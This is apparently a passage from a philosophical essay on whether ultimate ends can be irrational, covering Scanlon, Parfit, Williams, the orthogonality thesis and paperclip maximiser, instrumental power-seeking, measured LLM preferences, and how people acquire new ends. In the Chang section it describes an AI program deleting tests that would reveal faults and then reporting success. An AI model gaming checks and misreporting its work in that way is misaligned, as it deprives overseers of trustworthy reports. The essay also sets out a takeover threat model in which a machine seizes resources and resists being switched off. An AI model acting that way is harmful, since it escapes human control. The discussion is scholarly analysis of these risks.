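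*Finding Reasons for being Reasonable* (2015) argues that Rawls doesn't really keep the reasonable and the rational apart, because his own arguments make the reasonable look derived from the rational. If it could be derived that way, the keeper's unfairness would be a mistake about how to get what he wants. That is hard to believe when he plays only once, with a stranger who can't retaliate.

### Scanlon's narrow sense of "irrational"

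In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon reserves "irrational", in its clearest sense, for people whose attitudes go against their own judgments. A woman who judges that she has overwhelming reason to see a doctor but doesn't form an intention to go is irrational in this sense. So is a keeper who thinks he ought to give B half but keeps everything, though a keeper who sees no reason to share is not.

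Scanlon thinks this second keeper may still have a reason to share, because people can have reasons that don't depend on what they want, and can fail to see such a reason without being irrational. Parfit uses the word more broadly. He thinks people who know the facts can be irrational in what they want, whatever they think they have reason to want. The man who ignores pain on Tuesdays is irrational in Parfit's sense, but in Scanlon's only if he thinks he has reason to care about Tuesday's pain. Scanlon and Parfit could agree about all of the man's reasons and still disagree about whether to call him irrational.

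This shows how much of the dispute over the keeper is verbal:

| What "irrational" means | Is the keeper irrational? |
|---|---|
| His preferences are incoherent, or he pursues his ends badly | No |
| He acts against his own judgment about what he has reason to do | Only if he thinks he ought to share |
| He gives no weight to other people's interests for their own sake (Sibley's "unreasonable") | Yes |
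| He knows the facts and fails to respond to a reason they give him | Only if B's interests give him a reason to share |

Humeans and defenders of the value-based view can agree on the first three answers, but they disagree about whether the condition in the last answer holds.

### Reasons for someone who doesn't care

Worsnip shows in *Immorality and Irrationality* that some well-known arguments contain an unstated shift from one of these meanings to another. Philippa Foot compared morality to etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who don't care about etiquette, but it doesn't follow that they have any reason to obey it. Foot thought the same was true of moral rules. She wrote that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and that he isn't necessarily irrational, because he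 needn't defeat his own purposes.

Worsnip replies that this shows only that such a man can be coherent. If moral rules did give everyone reasons, a man who ignored them would be failing to respond to reasons, and Foot's remarks about defeating one's own purposes don't rule that out. Like Foot, Bernard Williams treats the charge of irrationality as a charge of incoherence. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argues that people who say a selfish man has a reason to change, whatever he wants, are really accusing him of irrationality, and that this accusation is "bluff". It may well be bluff if it means that the man's attitudes conflict with each other, but his critic can mean that he is ignoring a reason.

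Worsnip also gives an example that weakens the Humean explanation of why the keeper doesn't seem irrational. A man strongly wants to avoid doing anything wrong. He knows that eating meat causes a lot of animal suffering, but he believes, without good grounds, that this suffering doesn't matter much morally, so he eats meat. If he is wrong about that, even a Humean should say he has a reason to stop, because he wants to avoid wrongdoing. Yet in a sense he isn't irrational, since he lives by his own principles. So we can't infer that the keeper has no reason to share just because he doesn't seem irrational.

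Williams also had a more careful argument. If the keeper has a reason to share, he must be able to share for that reason, presumably because he has come to believe, correctly, that he has such a reason. Williams thought this meant that if the keeper deliberated rationally, he would come to want to share, whatever he had wanted before. But deliberation has to start from something a person already cares about, and the keeper cares only about money.

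Worsnip answers that "rational" is ambiguous here too. If deliberating rationally means making one's attitudes coherent, the keeper could do it perfectly and still not want to share, but people who believe in reasons that don't depend on existing desires never denied that. If it means responding to one's reasons, it may include starting to care about something new because one sees that it is worth caring about. Ruling that out assumes that all reasons depend on existing desires, which was the point in dispute. Williams's defenders could say that nobody can acquire a desire in this way, but Worsnip thinks Williams's opponents can simply deny this, so the result is at best a standoff. That seems right, though it shows only that the value-based view has not been defeated.

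The disagreement is easier to see when more than $10 is at stake. Sibley changes his example so that the man who keeps the money is already rich and the other person faces ruin. Many people would say it would be better for the second person to have the money. Sibley asks from whose point of view. An informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator would think so, but the rich man doesn't care about that spectator's preferences. A defender of the value-based view will answer that the other person's ruin is a reason for the rich man to share, whether or not he cares about it.

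How people use words cannot settle this. If a survey found that nearly everyone calls the rich man irrational, a Humean could say that they are using the word to condemn him. If nearly everyone refused to call him that, his critics could say that people keep the word for bad reasoning and use "selfish" for someone who ignores this kind of reason. A survey could also ask whether he has a reason to share. Widespread agreement that he does would carry some weight as an intuition, but most people care about strangers, so a Humean would expect them to give that answer.

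## The paperclip maximiser: would greater intelligence correct a strange end?

A machine could be as indifferent to people as Sibley's rich man, and far better at getting what it wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. In the usual story, the machine becomes much more intelligent than any human and turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. It has nothing against them, but they contain useful material and might try to switch it off.

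The machine's preferences are coherent. Suppose the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it. If the machine can have a million paperclips for certain or a 1 percent chance of a billion, it takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 10 million. It ranks all lotteries by expected number of paperclips, so it satisfies the four axioms, and the claim about criticism implies that its end is not irrational. Many people find this hard to believe, because they expect a mind that could outwit all of us to notice that paperclips aren't worth pursuing.

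### What the orthogonality thesis says

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that greater intelligence might not correct a strange end. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any ultimate end. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated end, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

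By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. He says that Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could be an excellent planner whether or not he is irrational. The orthogonality thesis therefore leaves open whether ends can be rationally criticised. A defender of the value-based view can accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and still hold that its end is irrational.

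Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Suppose Hume was wrong, and believing that suffering is bad is enough to make someone want to prevent it. The machine might still want paperclips so strongly that the desire to prevent suffering made no difference. Or it might be extremely intelligent without forming that belief. It might also work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

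### Possible, easy or likely

People use the thesis to mean at least three things: that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, that it would be no harder to build than a superintelligence with some other end, or that the machines people actually build are likely to have ends like this. Bostrom's thesis is only the first. He says in a note that it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever end we like. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend the first claim and then reason as if they had established the third. The complaint is fair, because something can be possible and still be very unlikely. It is possible to write a novel without the letter "e", for example, but almost no novels are written that way.

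It is hard to deny that an efficient paperclip maximiser is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, asks us to imagine a designer with unlimited time and computing power who wants to build one that could run in the real world. Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible has to say that this designer would fail. They also have to say that a rich human society, however determined, could not pursue paperclips effectively, which seems false.

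Armstrong's best argument about what we could build uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. We could connect the oracle to a much simpler machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine would use the oracle to find which of its options leads to the most paperclips, and take it. The combined system would be a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to claim either that nobody could build an oracle or that it would stop giving accurate answers when connected to the wrong machine. Armstrong says his arguments don't prove that we could build superintelligences with almost any end, but make it more likely.

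Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine whose ultimate end is making paperclips than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now than it was in 2012. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of human writing, and nobody programs an end into them. Getting one to pursue only paperclips might take a lot of work.

Some recent authors use these models as evidence about how likely the paperclip scenario is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that a superintelligence would misunderstand human instructions as badly as the stories suppose. Its author asked a model with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and the model refused. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of how language models judge situations from science fiction, concludes that general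 intelligence naturally brings common sense, and that this makes the paperclip scenario unlikely.

These observations make it less likely that a machine would make paperclips because it had misunderstood its owner. They are weaker evidence against a machine that understands its owner perfectly but has making paperclips as its end, since a confidence trickster also usually knows what his victims want without sharing their aims. Still, a model that has learned from people to refuse such requests is some evidence about the ends of machines made in the same way.

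### One kind of intelligence or two?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how others use the thesis to argue that AI could destroy humanity. They put the argument like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

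Müller and Cannon think both premises are true but are about different kinds of intelligence. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, like ours but greater, and premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. People can ask whether their goals are any good and sometimes change them as a result, so a machine that exceeds us in nearly every respect should be able to do so too. If premise 2 were about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon would want a new argument for it.

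Against the suggestion that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough by itself, Müller and Cannon argue that a program that can only find good moves in Go is no threat to anybody. To become one, it has to consider more than the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a program could think about all that but couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

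Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine can consider any thought we can, but won't necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the moon isn't. Whether it would accept that killing everyone has "negative utility" depends on what the phrase means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false when the number of wins stays the same. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine may well agree, and carry on, because it cares about Go. (Whether it would ever have reason to change its own end is a separate question.)

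This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. Robbing a bank is relevant to winning at Go, and the suffering of the bank's customers isn't, unless it affects the game. But Häggström's answer assumes that the machine can judge its goals only by what it already wants. He recognises this, and accepts that part of his case would fail if there were moral truths that motivated every sufficiently intelligent agent. So the objection counts against the claim about possibility only if "intelligence" includes an ability to recognise what is worth wanting. Bostrom's definition doesn't include that ability, and the question is whether something could be dangerously capable without it.

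Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, suggests calling the ability to question goals "wisdom" and keeping "intelligence" for the ability to pursue them. In one of his examples, a program told to clean up a software project deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code, then reports success. The distinction is useful, but Chang partly defends it by saying that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. Müller and Cannon could agree with that and conclude that general intelligence does imply wisdom.

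### Would it see what is worth wanting?

Some philosophers hope that a good enough reasoner would discover what is worth wanting and start to want it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and AI systems will come to agree on them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the right values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

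Häggström points out that greater intelligence would correct such an end only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If all three held for every possible agent, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be impossible. If they held only for most of the machines we might build, one would be possible but unlikely.

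The third requirement seems the hardest to meet. *Against Coercion* itself notes that moral laws differ from physical ones because we can break them. If people can know that something is wrong and do it anyway, it isn't clear why a machine couldn't. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that people who hope moral knowledge would make a machine act well misunderstand moral internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate whoever makes them. On many versions of that view, judging an act wrong gives someone some motivation to avoid it, but a stronger desire can outweigh that motivation. Bostrom adds that even if anyone who fully grasped the moral facts had to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack the ability to grasp them.

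None of this refutes the value-based view, on which an agent can have a reason and never respond to it. Parfit could say that the paperclip maximiser has overwhelming reason to stop but will never do so. A Humean would say it has no such reason, but both could predict the same behaviour.

Even if the hope came true, it might not be good for us. Suppose the right morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that a machine acting on this would convert all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way.

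### A stick of gum

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants the orthogonality thesis but disputes the next step in the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. That step is Bostrom's claim that almost any ultimate end gives a superintelligence an instrumental reason to acquire more resources, since these are useful for nearly everything. Sharadin asks what it means for acquiring resources to promote an end.

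On the natural view, an action promotes an end if it makes success more likely. Sharadin argues that we should always name the alternative we are comparing the action with. In Sharadin's example, Artie will get a job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and if he doesn't email one he will email the other. Emailing the head of department obviously helps him get the job, yet it doesn't improve his chances compared with what he would otherwise do. It promotes his end compared with emailing the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with emailing the dean.

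Whether Bostrom is right that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any end depends on the alternative. He is right if the alternative is having none, but this is alarming only if a machine has to choose between everything and nothing. The claim would be more alarming if the alternative were moderate resources, but in that case extreme resources don't promote every end. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

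A machine that cared only about the gum might use the extra money to make success slightly more certain, perhaps by paying someone to guard the shop. But making a million dollars first would take time, and the shop might close. Whether more resources help depends on the end and the situation, which is roughly what Sharadin says. Tarsney defends a limited version of Bostrom's idea. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of ends, but that we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

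The paperclip maximiser does not support Sharadin's argument, because it aims for as many paperclips as possible and can always use more steel. His argument does not affect any of the three claims about such a machine. It shows that a superintelligence with a strange end could be harmless, so the danger depends on which strange ends are likely.

### Do machines need values in order to think?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in the way the thesis requires. Evolution has given living things values that help them stay alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad, without having to work out whether the berry is poisonous. Such values limit what the animal has to consider. Without them, Heylighen thinks, any intelligence would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless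 facts and possible actions are relevant. No physical computer could evaluate every combination of them, so no machine could calculate a realistic utility function.

He thinks language models avoid this problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also thinks that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, and that they get their goals from users' requests.

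If the frame problem argument works, it threatens the claim about possibility, at least for machines that operate in the real world. But it seems to prove only that an intelligent machine needs some way of deciding what to pay attention to. A paperclip maximiser could learn to notice steel, factories and people who might damage it, and ignore poetry. It wouldn't need to calculate exactly how many paperclips every action would produce, any more than a chess program needs to examine every possible game. Evolution has also given different animals very different values, including some that are harmful to other animals.

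Heylighen's description of language models is more relevant to how likely a machine is to have a strange end. A machine that learns from human writing will probably pick up much of what people care about. But people have also cared about conquest and revenge, so this doesn't guarantee good ends.

### Asking a language model what it prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers used a selection and presented each pair in both orders.

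They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Since models sometimes answer the same question differently, each outcome got an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y was

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

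Utilities of this kind predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also checked sets of three outcomes for circles like Maurice's. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 percent of the time.

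This is good evidence that the answers are orderly, but the method has weaknesses. The models had to choose, so they couldn't answer that they had no view, which critics of Completeness think people should sometimes be allowed to do. A model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent between everything, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. Most of the results concern the models' stated preferences, which may differ from what they do when carrying out a task.

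Some of the measured preferences were also unpleasant. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, apparently valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. The researchers inferred this figure from curves fitted to many choices about different numbers of lives, rather than by asking for it directly, and they say the same model may deny having any such preference if asked. GPT-4o also discounted future money much as Ahmed's Alice discounted well-being, with a delay mattering more when it was about to begin. If it kept doing this as the dates approached, a trader could exploit it, so a model with few circular preferences can still be incoherent in other ways.

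More capable models had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. A moral realist might instead take it as a sign that intelligence leads to the same values everywhere, but the preferences included valuing one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, which is not an obvious moral truth.

The study doesn't show which outcomes, if any, the models want for their own sake. A preference for a parrot, for example, could be instrumental. The researchers could predict the utilities from patterns in the models' internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also tended to value some situations according to how likely these were to lead to good results. That suggests an orderly relation between means and ends, but it doesn't show whether any of those ends is ultimate.

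### Ends that come from training

If a language model has ultimate ends, it got them from training, which adjusted the numbers inside it until it produced roughly the kind of answers its developers wanted. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences to match those of a citizen assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. The model didn't choose its ends before or after the change, just as Ann didn't choose to grow up next to a marsh.

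A model's ends may be open to criticism even if nobody chose them, since beliefs that nobody chose can still be mistaken. A model that learned from a faulty atlas, for example, may put a city in the wrong country. If there are reasons for and against ultimate ends, a model could likewise have an end that it has reason not to have. If the Humean view is right, there are no such reasons, and there would be none even if the model had somehow chosen its end.

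## The student who wants to come to love music: deliberating about ends

People, unlike language models, sometimes sign up for training that they hope will change what they care about. The philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to value music for its own sake. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who takes the same class only for a good grade and would be happy to get it without ever understanding what people see in music. Jane wants good grades too, but she would refuse any shortcut that left her as indifferent to music as before. Because she doesn't love music yet, she has to force herself to listen to symphonies, and she promises herself chocolate if she keeps going a bit longer.

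Suppose the class works, and two years later Jane listens to symphonies simply because she loves them. She seems to have acquired an ultimate end on purpose, which is a difficulty for the claim that agents never choose their utility functions. A defender of the claim could reply that Jane's ultimate ends didn't change, or that they changed but she didn't choose the change. Two economists have worked out the first reply in detail.

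### Getting better at listening

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, try to explain behaviour without appealing to a change in tastes. Their title is a Latin saying that means "there is no disputing about tastes". People usually take it to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker prefer to read it as comparing tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. They think an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes when a person's behaviour changes.

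Music looks like a counterexample because, according to the economist Alfred Marshall, the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answer that what people want is the appreciation of music, which they produce by combining listening time with skill. Listening also builds skill, so a practised listener gets more appreciation from an hour of listening than a beginner.

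In a simplified version of their model, M = tS, where M is the amount of appreciation, t is hours of listening and S is skill. A unit of appreciation takes Jane 60 minutes when S is 1, but only 15 minutes when S has risen to 4. People usually choose more of something when they have to give up less to get it, and Jane now gives up a quarter as much time for each unit.

She won't necessarily spend more time listening, because she now needs less time for each unit. Her hours go up only if she wants more than four times as much appreciation at the new price. Here are three utility functions she might have, where Z is the number of hours she has left for everything else:

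| Jane's utility function | Weekly hours of listening when S = 1 | Weekly hours when S = 4 | Appreciation when S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z + 2√M | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Z + ln M | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Z − 1/M | 1 | ½ | 2 |

With the first function, a little extra listening is worth √(S/t) times as much to her as the same time spent on something else. She therefore adds hours until t equals S, going from one hour a week to four. Her friends would probably say that she has come to love music, but her utility function has not changed. With the third function, she gets twice as much appreciation as before from half as much listening.

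The full model also explains why Jane might start listening to music before she enjoys it. Her early listening is partly an investment, because it makes her later listening more rewarding. Older people have fewer years left to benefit, so Stigler and Becker expect a growing habit of listening to be more common among the young. Becker later developed a theory of rational addiction with Kevin Murphy. According to ArtsJournal's *Gary Becker, the economic way of thinking and the arts* (2014), people in that theory can foresee the benefits of changing their own wants and try to change them.

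If this account of Jane is right, she wanted to appreciate music all along and the class made that easier, so she hasn't chosen an ultimate end.

### Did her skill change, or her taste?

We can't tell from Jane's listening hours whether she has become more skilled or has come to care more about appreciation. If her skill stays at 1 but she comes to care twice as much about appreciation, her utility function changes from Z + 2√M to Z + 4√M, and she again goes from one hour a week to four. Quadrupling the skill inside the square root has the same effect as doubling the number in front of it, because 2√(4t) = 4√t.

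A teacher could help by measuring her skill separately, testing whether she can follow a theme through a movement or tell two performances apart. If her listening hours rise only when her scores do, that supports Stigler and Becker. If her hours rise sharply while her scores stay flat, a change in taste is more likely. The same goes for a critic with a perfect ear who stops caring about music. An economist could still insist that the tests had missed some part of the skill.

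Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by whether it leads to better predictions. For example, they predict that a tax will greatly reduce the use of something that becomes more rewarding with practice, like music, but will have little effect on the use of something that becomes less rewarding, like heroin. But someone who thinks exposure changes tastes could make the same prediction by assuming the right amount of change. Stigler and Becker also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, a difference that is hard to account for if everyone's tastes are much the same.

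Jane may also have liked music all along without knowing it. *Demand* (2011), a survey of the economics of culture, mentions a theory of "learning by consuming" alongside Stigler and Becker's. On that theory, people find out what they like by trying it. If that is right, some of Jane's classmates should discover that they dislike symphonies, however skilled they become.

The best evidence might be what Jane wants when her own listening isn't involved. Suppose she goes permanently deaf and then gives money to save the local orchestra. If she had only ever wanted to appreciate music herself, the orchestra would now be worth nothing to her. A fixed utility function could include the orchestra's survival as a separate item, but then that item must have been there before the class, when she didn't care whether the town had an orchestra. Wanting an orchestra to survive takes no skill, so a lack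 of skill can't explain her earlier indifference.

People also seem to want to change their tastes, not just their skills. McPherson (2018), in *Changes in Tastes*, points out that consumers spend a good deal of money on this, for example on music-appreciation classes and programmes to quit smoking, and argues that economists should allow for preferences about one's own tastes. Stigler and Becker's model shows that a big change in behaviour needn't involve a change in ultimate ends, but not that ultimate ends never change.

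### Working out what an end consists in

If Jane's ends did change, it matters whether she could have reasoned her way to the new one. Aristotle seems to deny that she could, since he says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, he says, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal people, but takes that for granted and considers how to do it.

David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that "means" is a misleading translation of Aristotle's Greek phrase, which is closer to "the things that are towards the end". These can include the parts of an end as well as the tools for reaching it. Someone who wants to get to London already knows what arriving would be, and only has to find a train. But if Jane wants a life with some beauty in it, she may have very little idea what that would be, and has to work out whether it would consist of music, a garden or something else.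 If she decides that it includes music, then listening to music is part of what she means by a beautiful life, rather than a tool for producing one. Aurel Kolnai had already argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* that people deliberate about ends too. Choosing a means usually involves deciding how much one end matters compared with the others that the choice would set back.

This kind of deliberation needs some standard, or Jane could fill in her vague end however she liked. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson proposes that people should specify an end in the way that best fits all their other ends. If Jane also wants to stay friends with her neighbours, she has a reason to take up the piano rather than the drums. Richardson (1994) goes on to argue that people can settle even their final ends rationally.

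A Humean can accept much of this. Jane starts with a vague ultimate end and reasons her way to a more definite one, which she then pursues for its own sake. In that sense she has chosen an ultimate end. But she didn't choose the vague end she started from. The test of fit is also a test of coherence, so someone with strange enough other ends could use it to settle on counting grass.

### Wanting something to live for

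*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) describes a different way of choosing an ultimate end. In its example, Kate is a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring other ends. Finding somebody to love is another such goal, which people achieve by coming to care about a particular person for that person's own sake.

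Schmidtz argues that Kate's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it, so surgery need not be only a means to having a career, even if she took it up in order to have one. He may have developed his love of writing partly to help him get a job at a research university, but it doesn't follow that he writes only for the job or that he will lose interest when he retires.

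The two cases differ in what happens if the earlier end disappears. If Kate became a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. But her wish to settle on a career is supposed to disappear once she settles on one, because that fulfils it, and her reasons for being a surgeon don't depend on still having that wish.

The distinction between choosing and pursuing seems right, and it is enough to show that people can adopt ultimate ends for reasons. It also fits the regress argument, because Kate's choice depends on an end she already had. Hubin mentions Schmidtz's maieutic ends in a note to *Desires, Whims and Values* and accepts that people's other desires can give them strong reasons to develop a new basic desire.

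Schmidtz wants to go further and leave no end without a justification. We begin with an instinct to survive, he argues, but the will to survive weakens unless we have something to live for. So we have a reason to look for things to live for, and to settle on a career or a person to love. Once we have found them, we need to survive to pursue them, which gives us a reason to survive beyond the original instinct. The justification is circular, but Schmidtz thinks the circle is harmless because each step depends on facts about human psychology. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, whereas other philosophers imagine a foundation that must keep supporting everything else.

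Schmidtz may be right that every link in such a life has a justification. But the man who counts blades of grass could justify his life the same way, since counting grass gives him something to live for and he needs to stay alive to do it. Schmidtz says we can compare possible ends by using the ones we didn't choose, such as survival and being good at what we do. The grass-counter can do well by those standards. So the argument explains why it is good for him to have some end, but a defender of the value-based view would still ask whether this one is worth having.

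Jane's case also differs from Kate's. Jane, the student in Callard's example, wants to love music in particular, because she suspects that she is missing something in it. If she only wanted something to love, and painting would have done just as well, she would have a maieutic end.

### Acting on a value you don't have yet

Callard calls Jane's effort aspiration, which she defines as a rational process by which people work to care about something new. She thinks the usual theories can't explain Jane's reason. If Jane says she listens because music is valuable in itself, she is pretending to love music more than she does. If she says she listens for the grade, she makes herself sound like Brad. She also can't be acting on both reasons side by side, because that would describe someone who already loved music but was, oddly, taking a beginners' class.

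Callard's solution is that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, a single reason with two sides. One side appeals to Jane as she is now, who responds to grades and chocolate, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. Such a reason anticipates a value she can't yet fully see. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) also considers what this means for views like Bernard Williams's, which tie a person's reasons to what she already cares about.

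If Callard is right, there may be a way around the regress argument, since Jane would be guided by a standard that isn't yet hers. But Katsafanas doubts that Jane needs a special kind of reason. He used to hate running and wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he kept at it, and eventually he came to love running itself. As he got fitter, running hurt less, and he noticed new things about it, such as the satisfaction of controlling his fatigue. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and the reasons gradually changed.

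He also points out that reasons often combine without simply adding up. An athlete who wants a challenging match wants more than difficulty, which he could get by putting rocks in his socks, and more than a win, which he could get by playing against children. Nobody concludes that he has a mysterious reason with two faces. Jane can't say much about what makes music valuable, but she can say that people she respects love it and that she would like to understand why.

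Katsafanas seems to have the stronger argument. Jane already has the ends she needs to get started, including her curiosity and her admiration for people who love music. It is hard to see why she would enrol without any such ends. Wolfson (2024) similarly complains in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for the things they are learning to value, and no actual desire to do them.

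Callard is more convincing about how slow the process is. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, describes Callard's view that a couple's saying "let's go for it" about having a child is only one part of a longer change, which includes imagining being parents and spending time with other people's children. Jane's change is similar. She chose to enrol and to keep listening, and she hoped to end up loving music, but she didn't choose to love it on any particular day. Whether she chose her new end therefore depends partly on what "choose" means. She did bring it about intentionally, in the way that people choose to get fit by choosing to train.

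### Could she skip the class?

Jane needs the class because she can't just decide to love music. Some formal models let an agent pick its own preferences directly, but people don't seem able to. Millgram argues that this inability isn't merely a limitation of human psychology. According to the abstract of his *Deciding to Desire* (1998), the explanation for it also shows that a widely held view of practical reasoning is false. He means instrumentalism, the view that all practical reasoning starts from desires that need no support from anything else.

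Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, and Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, both describe the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. If instrumentalism is true, a basic desire gives a person reasons to act without needing any grounds of its own.
2. If basic desires need no grounds, a person could rationally want whatever she liked, whenever it suited her.
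3. But it is impossible in principle to want things at will.
4. So instrumentalism is false.

Millgram uses an imaginary pill to defend the third step. Suppose Jane could take a pill that would make her want to hear a certain symphony every night. Producing the desire would then pose no practical difficulty. But Millgram thinks a desire is partly something a person reasons from. If Jane knew that her urge to hear the symphony came only from the pill, she would think it crazy to act on it, so on his view the urge wouldn't really be a desire.

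The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replied that if people could change their taste for broccoli at will, they could also change their desire to eat it at will. We can't, but only because of how we happen to be built. Shemmer thinks this is a poor example for defending instrumentalism, because someone who wants broccoli for its taste wants it partly as a means to a pleasant taste. As with Hume's fruit, the desire for pleasant tastes stays the same, so nobody has changed an ultimate end at will.

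Shemmer's own reply is better. If Jane would find it crazy to act on what the pill produces, then the pill failed to give her a real desire, but that doesn't show that nothing could produce one on demand. He adds that deciding to have a desire would be an action like any other, and a rational person would do it only when it served what she already wanted. That would partly explain why people wouldn't constantly change their desires even if they could.

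The intuition about the pill also weakens if we imagine its effects in more detail. Suppose that after taking it Jane is moved by the symphony, notices things in it, and is sorry when it ends. Then it no longer seems crazy for her to go to the concert. Many people know that they love a kind of music only because their parents played it, and they go on listening to it happily.

Millgram proposes instead that people learn from experience what is worth wanting. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he says that he went into philosophy expecting to establish lasting results. He decided that philosophy has none, but found that trying to solve its problems, and taking apart other people's solutions, was enormously rewarding. He hadn't known beforehand that this was worth doing. He thinks that people who move between specialised jobs and ways of life can't arrive with all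 the goals they will need. He also thinks instrumentalism suits creatures about as simple as migrating birds, which can get by with a desire to fly south when winter is coming.

If Millgram is right, Jane doesn't choose to value music any more than she chooses to believe that it is raining. She puts herself in a position to find out whether music is worth caring about. She could be disappointed, and if she does come to value music, she could still be wrong to.

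Buckareff considers a simpler explanation, based on the work of the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness can predict that he will enjoy the next one. He already wants a drink he will enjoy, so he orders a Guinness. He has learned an ordinary fact and applied it to an existing desire. Millgram answers that in a really new area of life, people often have no existing desire that the new fact could serve. Buckareff isn't sure this answer is enough, and it does seem hasty, because very general desires, such as wanting to enjoy oneself or to understand things, apply almost anywhere.

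But those general desires don't fully explain Jane either, if she ends up caring about the orchestra after she has gone deaf. By then, what she wants no longer serves her old desire for enjoyment. Experience has changed her ends. Millgram would say that the music class did this by teaching her something true, while a Humean can say that it only caused her to love music, as a class in counting grass might have caused her to love counting grass.

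### Choosing which desires count

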